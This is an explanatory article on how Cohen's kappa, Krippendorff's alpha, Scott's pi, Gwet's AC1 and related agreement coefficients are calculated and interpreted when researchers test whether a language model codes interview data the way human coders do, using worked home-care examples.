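# Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha as tests of whether a language model codes qualitative data like a human

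## What does it mean for two coders to agree on a theme?

Qualitative coding means labelling pieces of text by what they express, to find patterns in material such as interviews and open-ended survey answers. Social scientists and health researchers depend on it, as do aid agencies, which use it to analyse needs assessments, community consultations and complaints, according to the benchmark study *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026). The work is slow, and researchers increasingly hand it to a large language model (LLM), a system such as Claude or GPT that produces text in response to written instructions. To justify this, they have people label some of the same material and report a coefficient of their agreement with the model, most often Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Both measure how far two sets of labels match beyond what chance would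 produce.

### From a passage to a theme

Suppose a researcher interviews home-care workers about their hours, and one of them (invented here) answers:

> "They moved us onto the new rota app in March. I never know before Thursday what I'm working the week after, so I can't book the childminder. My manager's good about it, she'll swap things if she can. But you don't like to keep asking."

The researcher first divides the transcript into segments, the pieces of text that each receive a label. A segment can be a sentence, an answer or a longer passage. Here, each sentence is a segment. This choice affects coding, because a coder who sees "But you don't like to keep asking" on its own has little idea what it is about. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, warn that how researchers divide their data can change its meaning.

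A code is a label, such as *unpredictable hours*, that a coder applies to a segment to record what it expresses. The codebook contains the written definitions and rules that coders follow. For *HPV-related oropharyngeal cancer early detection in gay and bisexual men*, a study of healthcare providers, two coders wrote a codebook with a title, a definition, specific uses and sample quotations for its codes. The final version had 45 codes. An entry for the home-care study might read: "*Support from manager*: apply where the speaker describes something a manager does, or offers to do, that makes the job easier. Do not apply to general praise." The third sentence of the passage qualifies because the manager swaps shifts, but "My manager's good about it" alone would not.

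Themes, which come last, are broader patterns of meaning, usually built from several codes. After forty interviews, the researcher may notice that *unpredictable hours*, *support from manager* and *reluctance to ask* often appear together, and conclude that flexibility in this job works as a personal favour, even if no worker put it that way. A theme does not have to follow the most frequent codes. McDonald and colleagues describe it as whatever recurring meaning is salient to the research question.

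An LLM coder, meaning a language model together with its prompt and settings, receives the same task in writing. The prompt is built around the codebook (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*). The researcher pastes in the definitions and rules, perhaps with a few labelled examples, then sends the segments and requires an answer in a fixed format. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had their LLM coders mark a code as "present", "absent" or "undecidable" and justify each choice. The model had first picked out the excerpts likely to match the codebook, so any passage it missed never reached the coders. A language model's answer is the most probable continuation of the text it has received, which, as Fang and colleagues point out, need not be the correct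 label.

Two researchers and an LLM coder might code the passage like this:

| Segment | First researcher | Second researcher | LLM coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| They moved us onto the new rota app in March. | no code | no code | unpredictable hours |
| I never know before Thursday what I'm working… | unpredictable hours | unpredictable hours | unpredictable hours |
| My manager's good about it… | support from manager | support from manager | support from manager |
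| But you don't like to keep asking. | reluctance to ask | no code | reluctance to ask |

The second researcher and the LLM coder each agree with the first researcher on three of the four segments, but their disagreements are of different kinds. The second researcher thought a vague remark had too little detail to code. The LLM coder applied *unpredictable hours* to a sentence that only mentions a rota.

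When a study reports that two coders "agreed on the themes", the number normally measures their agreement on the codes assigned to segments, from which somebody later built the themes. Two researchers could assign the same codes to every segment and still disagree about a theme, such as whether flexibility in home care is a favour.

### Codes fixed in advance and codes found in the data

In deductive coding the coder applies a codebook fixed in advance, while in inductive coding the researcher develops codes and themes from the data. *Comparing the Efficacy and Efficiency of Human and Generative AI* describes two human teams that coded the same text messages, one inductively and one deductively. The two members of the inductive team each drafted a codebook from the messages, then agreed on a single version, applied it, compared their results and condensed the codes into themes. The deductive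 team started with a list of suggested codes from established theories of behaviour change, such as the health belief model, and based its codebook on them.

Agreement coefficients suit deductive coding best, since both coders choose from the same list. Two people who code inductively may produce entirely different codes, which can't be matched until they adopt a common codebook. Some qualitative researchers have a more fundamental objection to measuring agreement, and *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) calls intercoder reliability a "somewhat controversial topic" while defending its benefits.

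### Why a second person codes the same material

Content analysts, who turn texts into countable data, have long had a second person code some of the material. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) describes the worry that the data might record one person's idiosyncrasies instead of properties of the text that others could also find. If two people work separately from the same codebook and label the segments alike, a third person would probably label them that way too. The textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability* gives more modest reasons. Researchers can use disagreements to find unclear definitions, and they can hardly persuade readers of a pattern that nobody else can recognise.

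Percent agreement alone is poor evidence that two coders agree on a theme. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, imagine two coders who sort 100 items into "has the property" and "lacks it" without knowing what the property is. They would agree on about half the items by chance. Kappa and alpha subtract the agreement expected by chance.

Researchers can use agreement on a small sample to infer that the rest of the material is coded reliably. For *Co-creation of health-enabling initiatives in food retail*, two researchers independently coded one interview transcript and obtained a kappa between 0.75 and 0.90 on each code. The lead author then coded the remaining eight transcripts alone. Researchers who use an LLM as a coder make the same inference on a larger scale, with people coding perhaps a few hundred segments and the model tens of thousands.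 For any such inference, Hayes and Krippendorff say the doubly coded material should be a random sample of the whole, or close to one, and the coders must work independently of each other.

### The same answer and the correct answer

McDonald and colleagues define reliability as the degree to which a measure produces the same answer, and validity as the degree to which it gives the correct one. If both researchers misread "you don't like to keep asking" as a complaint about the manager, they agree perfectly and are both wrong. Lombard and colleagues treat reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) observe in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that a rule that counts keywords is very easy to reproduce but usually captures the concept badly. For example, counting the word "rota" would give perfectly reliable results but would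 be a rather poor way to measure unpredictable hours.

Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar who devised alpha, divides reliability into three kinds, which Krippendorff sets out in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a coding program:

- **Stability**: the same coder codes the same material again and reaches the same result.
- **Reproducibility** (the guide uses "replicability"): different coders, working independently from the same instructions, reach the same result.
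- **Accuracy**: the coding matches a trusted standard.

People often fall short on stability. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) reports that mismatches between a model and the human coding rose modestly over the last 200 documents of a dataset, and the researchers suspected that the human coders had grown tired. Running an LLM coder twice tests only its stability. The model does not tire, and with randomness turned down and a fixed starting seed, it will return nearly the same labels on the second run, although Fang and colleagues caution that companies may change their hosted models without notice.

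Comparing a model's labels with a human's tests the model's accuracy only if the human labels are correct. Researchers often present the comparison as a test of accuracy by calling the human labels a "gold standard". Nakamura and colleagues list three possible explanations for a mismatch: the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one defensible reading. The comparison alone does not show which explanation is right. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* examined cases where the model had apparently applied a code wrongly. The human label departed from the codebook's definition in 66% of these cases in a dataset of Reddit posts and in 96% in a dataset about sustainability.

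In most studies, comparing an LLM's coding with a human's tests reproducibility. Krippendorff requires coders to work only from identical written instructions, and warns that undocumented training, or settling doubts by consensus, produces deceptively high agreement. Human teams regularly do both. An LLM takes no part in that training or those discussions, so comparing it with human coders is in one respect a stricter test of what the codebook contains. This advantage disappears if the researcher keeps rewording the prompt until the output matches the human labels and then reports agreement on those same segments.

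Krippendorff ranks accuracy as the strongest evidence, followed by reproducibility and then stability, but his 2007 article with Hayes calls reproducibility "arguably" the strongest and most feasible kind to test. The difference matters little in practice because trusted standards are rare, since researchers who already had the right code for every segment would not need coders. Krippendorff allows for a standard that covers only a small subsample. Researchers with an LLM coder could create one by coding a few hundred segments carefully enough to trust the result, and then test the model's accuracy against it.

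### Three kinds of error

Imagine 1,000 segments, of which 200 really do express *unpredictable hours*, and a coder who gets 40 of the 1,000 wrong.

Random errors have no pattern. A coder who is tired or clicking too fast misses the code in 20 segments and wrongly applies it to 20 others, so the total number of segments given the code is still 200.

Directional errors lean one way, as in overcoding, where a coder applies a code too often. An LLM coder that applies *unpredictable hours* wherever a rota comes up would find all 200 and add 40 that do not belong, for a total of 240. Scores also leaned high when Fang and colleagues had a model rate how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2. Of the ten scores they compared with experts' scores, three matched and seven were one point too high. The model's written reasoning for one of the seven suggests that it scored too high because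 it gave credit for goals being measurable and actionable, which are separate qualities from being specific.

Differential error is miscoding whose rate depends on something under study, such as who is speaking. Say half of the 200 segments come from night staff and half from day staff, and night staff complain less directly. If the LLM coder misses 40 of the night staff's segments and none of the others, the study will report 60 complaints from night staff and 100 from day staff, and conclude that night staff mind less. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites interview research by Ashwin and colleagues in which LLM coders' errors correlated with interviewees' characteristics and distorted the conclusions.

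Each of these coders is right on 960 segments out of 1,000.

Fang and colleagues class both directional and differential error as systematic error, which they treat as a threat to validity, whereas random error mainly weakens the relationships a study can detect. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "systematic" differently in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*. They reserve it for errors that arise from ambiguity in the task, which they expect people and models to share, and count a model's own faults as random. The rota habit would be a random error by their definition.

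### Coders who err independently

Agreement between two people is persuasive because we assume that their errors are independent. If so, they will seldom make the same error on the same segment, and a match probably reflects something in the text. But coders with the same training can share a blind spot, so *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* describes agreement coefficients as necessary but not sufficient. Still, one person's habits affect only the segments that person codes.

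An LLM coder that mistakes any mention of a rota for a complaint about hours may do so throughout the corpus. A second run is not an independent check because, as *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) points out, repeated calls to one model share the same training. A human coder working on a sample will disagree with some of those labels. But kappa, as Xu and colleagues complain, combines every error into a single score, so it does not separate the rota mistakes from slips and judgement calls. It is unclear whether a statistic designed for coders who err independently can validate a coder that makes the same mistake every time.

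## How are Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and related coefficients calculated?

To calculate any of these coefficients, a researcher first counts matches and mismatches. Suppose one person and an LLM coder both go through 200 segments of the home-care interviews and decide whether *unpredictable hours* applies to each. The counts below are invented, and even enough to keep the arithmetic easy:

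| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human: no | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The coders match on 160 of the 200 segments, so observed agreement is 0.80. Some of those matches would have occurred even if neither coder had read the text. If chance agreement is 0.50, reading could have added at most another 0.50, and it added 0.30. The coefficient is the fraction of the possible gain that the coders achieved:

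(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and an older coefficient called S all share this formula. A value of 1 means that the coders matched on every segment, 0 means that they matched exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they matched less often than that. The model here matched the human on 80% of the segments, even though the coefficient is 0.60. The coefficient also doesn't measure what share of the segments the model coded correctly.

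Researchers cannot observe chance agreement, because the coders did read the text. They have to assume how a coder who ignored the text would choose codes, and the coefficients differ in this assumption.

### What would a coder who ignored the text do?

The simplest assumption is that such a coder picks every code equally often. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein based the coefficient S on this assumption in 1954. With k codes, two coders who pick independently match on 1/k of the segments, which is 0.50 for a yes/no decision. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) is the same coefficient for yes/no codes. Its chance agreement is always 0.50, so it equals twice the observed agreement minus 1, or 0.60 here.

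Scott objected in 1955 that researchers could raise S by adding codes that nobody uses. Suppose the two coders could also have chosen "undecidable" but never did. Their labels would be the same, but chance agreement would fall to one third and S would rise from 0.60 to 0.70.

Scott's own coefficient, pi, replaces the fair coin with a weighted one. A coder who ignored the text would still say yes about as often as the content warrants, and the best available estimate of that rate is the share of yes labels across both coders, p. In the example, 200 of the 400 labels are yes, so p is 0.5. Two coders who each independently say yes at that rate both say yes with probability p² and both say no with probability (1 − p)². Chance agreement is the sum, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and pi is 0.60.

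Jacob Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, calculates the agreement expected if both coders coded at random and independently, each at their own rate. If the human codes yes at rate h and the model at rate m, chance agreement is hm + (1 − h)(1 − m). Here both rates are 0.5, so kappa is also 0.60.

Kappa and pi differ only when one coder applies the code more often than the other. Suppose that in all 40 disagreements the model applied the code and the human did not. The human would then have applied it 80 times and the model 120. The pooled share is still 0.5, so pi stays at 0.60. But the chance agreement used in Cohen's kappa falls to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and kappa rises to about 0.62. With the same observed agreement, kappa is higher when the disagreements are mostly in one direction.

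Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a disqualifying fault. They argue that a difference in how often two coders use a code is evidence of unreliability, yet it is included in kappa's baseline. Artstein and Poesio agree that pi or alpha is the right choice for testing reproducibility, which is whether a codebook gives the same result when other coders use it, but they see a separate use for kappa. They imagine an optimistic stock analyst who tends to recommend buying and a pessimistic one who tends to recommend selling. The two will often disagree, so their advice is not very reproducible. When they do agree on a stock, though, their agreement is more convincing than that of two analysts with the same temperament. Artstein and Poesio also note that the gap between pi and kappa is usually small in practice.

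Kilem Gwet introduced the coefficient AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) because pi and kappa are sometimes unexpectedly low when coders agree on nearly everything. Xie (2013), who favours AC1 over kappa, describes chance agreement as what happens when at least one coder guesses or labels at random. Gwet assumes that coders guess only on some segments, and that two people guessing between yes and no match half the time. He estimates the share of guessed segments as 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when yes and no are equally common and shrinks towards 0 as either becomes more common. Chance agreement is half of that, 2p(1 − p). In the example it is again 0.50, and AC1 is 0.60.

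Menzner and Leidner (2026) show in *Multi-Label Agreement* that, for a yes/no code, AC1's chance agreement is exactly 1 minus Scott's. Both equal 0.50 when half the labels are yes, but they move in opposite directions as the code becomes rarer, so the choice between them matters a great deal for rare codes. A zero also means something different in each coefficient. Menzner and Leidner therefore advise researchers to name their main coefficient in advance and to report it with observed agreement, prevalence and at least one other coefficient.

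### Three or more coders

Three coders can partly agree on a segment. In 1971 Joseph Fleiss handled this by counting the pairs of coders who agree. If two coders say yes and one says no, one of the three pairs agrees, so the segment scores one third. The observed agreement is the mean score over all segments.

Fleiss' kappa can be calculated for the home-care passage in the previous section, where two researchers and an LLM coder labelled four segments. All three agreed on the sentences about Thursday and about the manager, which score 1 each. Only one of the three pairs of coders agreed on each of the other two segments, the rota sentence and "But you don't like to keep asking", which score one third each. Observed agreement is the average of these scores, 0.67. Among the twelve labels, *unpredictable hours* appears four times, *support from manager* three times, *reluctance to ask* twice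 and "no code" three times. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares, as in Scott's pi, which is 0.26. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.67 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or about 0.55.

Fleiss's generalised kappa pools the coders' labels, so with two coders it reduces to Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa (Gwet, 2020, *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*). Other coefficients do extend Cohen's kappa to several coders, so a study that reports "kappa" for three coders should say which formula it used.

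A single figure for a mixed team can also hide how well the model agrees with the human coders. The 0.67 is an average over three pairs, one of which does not involve the model, and it does not show that the LLM coder matched the second researcher on only two of the four segments. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, Carletta suggests counting only the pairs that include a particular coder when that coder serves as the standard. A researcher can likewise count only the pairs that include the model, and report human–human agreement separately.

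### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff works with disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

If disagreement is defined as 1 minus agreement, the formula for Krippendorff's alpha is the common formula rearranged. Alpha has the advantage of allowing some disagreements to count more than others and coders to skip segments.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts with a coincidence matrix. An ordinary table of counts keeps the human in the rows and the model in the columns. In a coincidence matrix the researcher enters each segment twice, once in each order, so a segment with one yes and one no adds one yes–no pair and one no–yes pair. The matrix contains 400 labels instead of 200 segments and no longer records who assigned them:

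| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Observed disagreement is the share of pairs off the diagonal, 80/400 = 0.20. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of 400 differ. Whichever label is drawn first, 200 of the remaining 399 differ from it, so the probability is 200/399, or 0.501. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.501 = 0.601.

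The extra 0.001 comes from drawing the second label from 399 labels instead of 400. When two coders label every item with unordered codes, this small-sample correction is the only difference between alpha and Scott's pi. It matters when there is little data. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two coders agree on six of ten items and alpha is 0.095, where pi would be 0.048. For the four home-care segments, alpha is 0.58 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.55.

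On the 200 segments, the coefficients compare as follows, where p is the pooled share of yes labels and h and m are the human's and the model's own shares:

| Coefficient | Chance agreement for a yes/no code | Assumed behaviour of a coder who ignores the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, PABAK | 1/2 | tosses a fair coin | 0.60 |
| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | p² + (1 − p)² | says yes at the pooled rate | 0.60 |
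| Cohen's kappa | hm + (1 − h)(1 − m) | says yes at that coder's own rate | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | tosses a fair coin, but only on guessed segments | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | as pi, drawing without replacement | draws labels from the common pool | 0.601 |

They agree this closely only because both coders say yes exactly half the time.

### Ordered codes and missing codes

Codes such as *unpredictable hours* and *support from manager* have no order. Statisticians call such data nominal and treat any two different codes as equally far apart, with a distance of 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. But some coders rate segments on a scale, where disagreements can be small or large. With nominal distances, each one-point error that the model in the previous section made on students' study goals would count as much as if it had given a 2 where the expert gave a 0.

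To calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the researcher weights each pair of labels by a distance before adding up the observed and expected disagreement. For interval data, where the steps on the scale are equal, the distance is the squared difference between the two values, so a one-point disagreement counts as 1 and a two-point disagreement counts as 4.

For ordinal data, where ranks are ordered but may be unequally spaced, the distance between two ranks is larger when coders assigned more labels in that range. The researcher adds up all labels from one rank to the other, counting only half of those at the two ends, and squares the sum. In Krippendorff's example, coders used rank 1 nine times, rank 2 thirteen times and rank 3 ten times. The distance from rank 1 to rank 3 is (4.5 + 13 + 5)² = 22.5², or about 506, and the distance from rank 1 to rank 2 is (4.5 + 6.5)² = 121.

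The choice of distance can change alpha considerably. In that example, with four coders and twelve items, alpha is 0.74 with nominal distances, 0.82 with ordinal and 0.85 with interval. The gap is larger in an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, where five coders read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger's chances from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Most disagreements were only one step wide, so ordinal alpha was 0.76, while nominal alpha was 0.48. Cohen added a weighted version of kappa in 1968 that also gives partial credit for near misses.

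Artstein and Poesio warn that this flexibility is a problem when no distance is obviously right, such as when coders give a segment several codes. Researchers can then justify several distances, and each produces a different alpha from the same labels. A reader can't interpret an alpha for a rating scale without knowing which distance the researcher used.

Alpha can also be calculated when some labels are missing. A segment labelled by m coders produces m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and the researcher gives each pair a weight of 1/(m − 1) so that every label counts once, however many coders there were. For example, a segment with three labels produces six pairs, each with a weight of one half, for a total weight of three. A segment with only one label produces no pairs, so it is left out. In Krippendorff's example, seven of the 48 possible labels are missing and one more is the only label on its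 segment, which leaves 40 labels in the calculation.

This suits LLM studies, where the model labels everything and several people may each label a different part. But the researcher has to decide which answers count as missing. Suppose that, in the worked table, the model had answered "undecidable" on 20 of the 40 segments where it disagreed with the human, ten from each disagreement cell. Treating those answers as missing removes the 20 segments from the calculation and raises alpha from 0.60 to 0.78, although the model is no better at recognising *unpredictable hours*. A study that drops such answers should report how many it dropped.

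### How much can a small sample establish?

The 200 segments are usually a sample from a much larger set, and another sample would have given a somewhat different kappa. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the kappa for the whole set. A common approximation for N segments starts with the standard error:

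standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement)) / ((1 − chance agreement) × √N)

For the worked table, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20) / (0.50 × √200) = 0.057. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the kappa of 0.60, from 0.49 to 0.71.

If the proportions in the table stay the same and only the number of segments changes, the interval changes like this:

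| Segments coded by both | Kappa | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.38 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

Halving the width of kappa's confidence interval takes four times as many segments. With 50 segments, a researcher can rule out random labelling but little else. Showing that agreement is high takes more segments. For example, a study with balanced codes and a kappa of 0.85 needs about 430 before the lower end of the interval is above 0.80.

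Many papers instead report that kappa is significantly greater than zero, as it is in the worked table. Cohen called this trivial in 1960, according to Artstein and Poesio, because anyone who trains coders expects agreement far above chance. It is more useful to estimate how far agreement might fall below the level the study needs.

Hayes and Krippendorff estimate the uncertainty in alpha by bootstrapping, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the whole set. A program draws pairs of labels at random from the data, calculates alpha, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. For the 40 election articles, where alpha was 0.76, the interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81. The share of results below a chosen minimum estimates the probability that the true alpha is below it. For these articles, that probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70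 and about 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

Researchers should check which standard error formula their software uses. Gwet found that the usual one for Fleiss' kappa, which SPSS and an R package both implemented, is valid only if the coders do not agree beyond chance. It can therefore be used to test whether kappa differs from zero, but not to calculate a confidence interval. Gwet simulated seven coders labelling 3,500 items, drew 100,000 samples at each of several sizes between 10 and 50 items, and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true kappa. With the usual formula, they did so only 56% to 60% of the time. With a corrected formula, they did so 93% of the time for samples of ten items and almost 95% for samples of fifty.

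Even a correct interval covers only some of the uncertainty. The simple formula treats segments as independent, and Hayes and Krippendorff list independence among their requirements. Twenty answers from one care worker will probably resemble each other, so 200 segments from ten interviews contain less information than 200 segments from 200 interviews. If one person provided all the human labels, kappa measures the model's agreement with that person, and the interval doesn't show how much kappa would change with a different human coder.

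Rarer codes also require more segments. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, from the coding software maker ATLAS.ti, gives Krippendorff's rule of thumb that each code should occur often enough to yield at least five agreements by chance. If each coder applies a code to half of the segments, both will apply it by chance to the same quarter of them, so 20 segments are enough. If each applies it to a tenth, both will apply it by chance to only one segment in a hundred, so the sample needs 500.

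### Where the thresholds came from

Most researchers judge a coefficient against one of two scales. The stricter scale treats 0.80 as good and values from 0.67 to 0.80 as enough for only tentative conclusions. The other labels ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" and "substantial".

The stricter scale comes from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace 0.80 to a remark there that correlations between hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when the variables' reliability was below 0.8. Random miscoding weakens correlations, and below that level it was often enough to hide them. The threshold was therefore a practical observation about one kind of analysis, and it applied only if the disagreements were random. They are not random if a model codes every mention of a rota as *unpredictable hours*.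 Disagreements that follow a pattern can create or strengthen a correlation, and Krippendorff advised analysts to look for patterns before using the data.

In 1996 Carletta recommended kappa to computational linguists, passing on the two cut-offs and Krippendorff's warning that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the coding will be used. Researchers adopted the cut-offs more readily than the warning, and in 2008 Reidsma and Carletta complained that the field regarded 0.8 as "some kind of magical reliability cut-off".

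According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff's original description of the 0.67 boundary was "highly tentative and cautious", and by 2004 Krippendorff was calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". A 2002 textbook by Neuendorf concluded that everyone would accept 0.90, that 0.80 would do in most situations, and that opinions differed widely below that. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". They built an example of 100 utterances in three categories where Scott's pi is 0.7995 and Cohen's kappa is 0.8013, so the coding fails a 0.80 threshold with pi but passes with kappa. The example shows that a narrow pass means little, although such cases are probably rare, since it took a lot of experimenting to find one.

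The words come from medical statistics. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed how two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted patients' records into four classes from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of 69 New Orleans patients, which works out at kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. To have consistent names for such results, the authors drew up a list:

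| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81 and higher |
| Substantial | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| Fair | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| Slight | from 0 to 0.20 |
| Poor | negative values |

They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example. They gave no evidence that a "substantial" kappa is enough for any purpose. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints a later version by Altman that labels 0.61 to 0.80 "good" and anything higher "very good", and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on the use.

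The worked table's 0.60 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's cut-offs. Its interval, 0.49 to 0.71, extends into Landis and Koch's "substantial" range and includes Krippendorff's cut-off of 0.67, so 200 segments are too few to tell whether agreement is above or below either threshold.

A fixed threshold is also harder to reach in some studies than in others, because kappa depends on the number of codes. Suppose two coders each choose the right code 85% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong codes. With two equally common codes, they both choose correctly on 72% of segments and make the same mistake on another 2%, so kappa is 0.49. With ten equally common codes, they hardly ever make the same mistake, so observed agreement falls slightly. But chance agreement drops from 0.50 to 0.10, and kappa rises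 to 0.69. The coders would fail a threshold of 0.67 with two codes and pass it with ten, although they are equally accurate.

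## Why can coders who mostly agree get a low kappa?

Kappa depends on how common a code is as well as on how often the coders match. In the previous section's worked table, a person and an LLM coder each applied *unpredictable hours* to half of 200 segments, matched on 160 of them and had a kappa of 0.60. Suppose they then code the same segments for *reluctance to ask*, which is rarer:

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
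|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Human: no | 20 | 155 | 175 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The coders again match on 160 segments, but kappa is only 0.09. PABAK is still 0.60 because it depends only on observed agreement, and AC1 rises to 0.74.

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. They also described a second paradox, in which kappa can rise when two coders differ more in how often they use a code. Statisticians have argued ever since about whether these results are faults in kappa or fair descriptions of poor data.

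### Rare codes

Each coder said no to 175 of the 200 segments. Two coders who said no that often at random would agree on about 78% of the segments. These coders agreed on 80%, a gain of 2 percentage points out of a possible 22. They both said yes to five segments, compared with about three expected by chance.

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed measuring agreement separately for yes and no. Positive agreement is twice the number of items both coders marked yes, divided by the total number of yes labels from both coders, which here is 10/50, or 0.20. When either coder applied *reluctance to ask*, the other did so only one time in five. Negative agreement is the same calculation for no, 310/350, or 0.89. Positive agreement is the same measure as the F1 score, which many computer scientists report when they test a model against human labels.

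The coders' negative agreement of 0.89 is only slightly above the 0.875 they would reach by ignoring the text and saying no 87.5% of the time. Correcting it for chance gives (0.886 − 0.875) / (1 − 0.875) = 0.09, and correcting positive agreement gives (0.20 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.09. Both results equal kappa, as they always do when the coders use the code equally often. These coders agreed on the presence or absence of the code barely more than they would have by chance.

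The effect can be large enough to reverse a study's conclusion. *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) compares two invented pairs of coders who each label 100 uses of the word "okay" as an acceptance or an acknowledgement and agree on 90. Kappa is 0.80 when the labels are evenly split, but −0.048 when 95% are acceptances. A larger sample with the same proportions would not change these values. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real case, in which two examiners rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53, of which 52 were yes. Kappa was 0.18. Changing the matches to 27 yeses and 26 noes, while keeping the disagreements the same, raised it to 0.77.

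In the extreme case, one coder gives every segment the same answer, and kappa is zero if the other coder's answers vary. For example, if the model always says yes and the human says yes 90% of the time, they agree on 90% of segments, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90%. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 for subsets where one coder gave only one answer. If both coders give every segment the same single answer, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed for all 14 models. That zero is presumably a placeholder, because kappa is either 1 or undefined when raters agree perfectly.

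Kappa is also less stable for a rare code. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that kappa's standard errors are typically large when one answer dominates. If the two coders had both said yes on ten of the segments where they disagreed in each table, five from each disagreement cell, kappa would rise from 0.60 to 0.70 for *unpredictable hours* and from 0.09 to 0.41 for *reluctance to ask*. By the simple formula in the previous section, the 95% interval for the original kappa of 0.09 runs from −0.17 to 0.34.

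### When the model applies a code more often

Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin proposed two indices in 1993 to show how much each paradox affects a given kappa. The prevalence index is the number of segments both coders marked yes minus the number both marked no, divided by the total number of segments. It is 0 when the two counts are equal and approaches 1 or −1 as the coders jointly give the same answer to nearly every segment. The bias index is the difference between the number of segments only the first coder marked yes and the number only the second did, divided by the same total. "Bias" here means only that one coder says yes more often than the other.

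For a yes/no code, the two indices and PABAK determine kappa completely:

kappa = (PABAK − prevalence index² + bias index²) / (1 − prevalence index² + bias index²)

For *reluctance to ask*, the prevalence index is (5 − 155)/200 = −0.75 and the bias index is 0, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.5625) / (1 − 0.5625) = 0.09. A lopsided code lowers kappa because the squared prevalence index is subtracted from both the top and the bottom of the fraction, while a difference between the coders' rates raises kappa because the squared bias index is added to both.

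The next table shows what happens to each code if, in all 40 disagreements, only the model coded the segment yes. Observed agreement is 0.80 in every column.

| | Common code, disagreements split evenly | Common code, all disagreements model-only | Rare code, disagreements split evenly | Rare code, all disagreements model-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes / both no | 80 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 5 / 155 | 5 / 155 |
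| Human only / model only | 20 / 20 | 0 / 40 | 20 / 20 | 0 / 40 |
| Segments coded yes by human / model | 100 / 100 | 80 / 120 | 25 / 25 | 5 / 45 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.600 | 0.615 | 0.086 | 0.162 |
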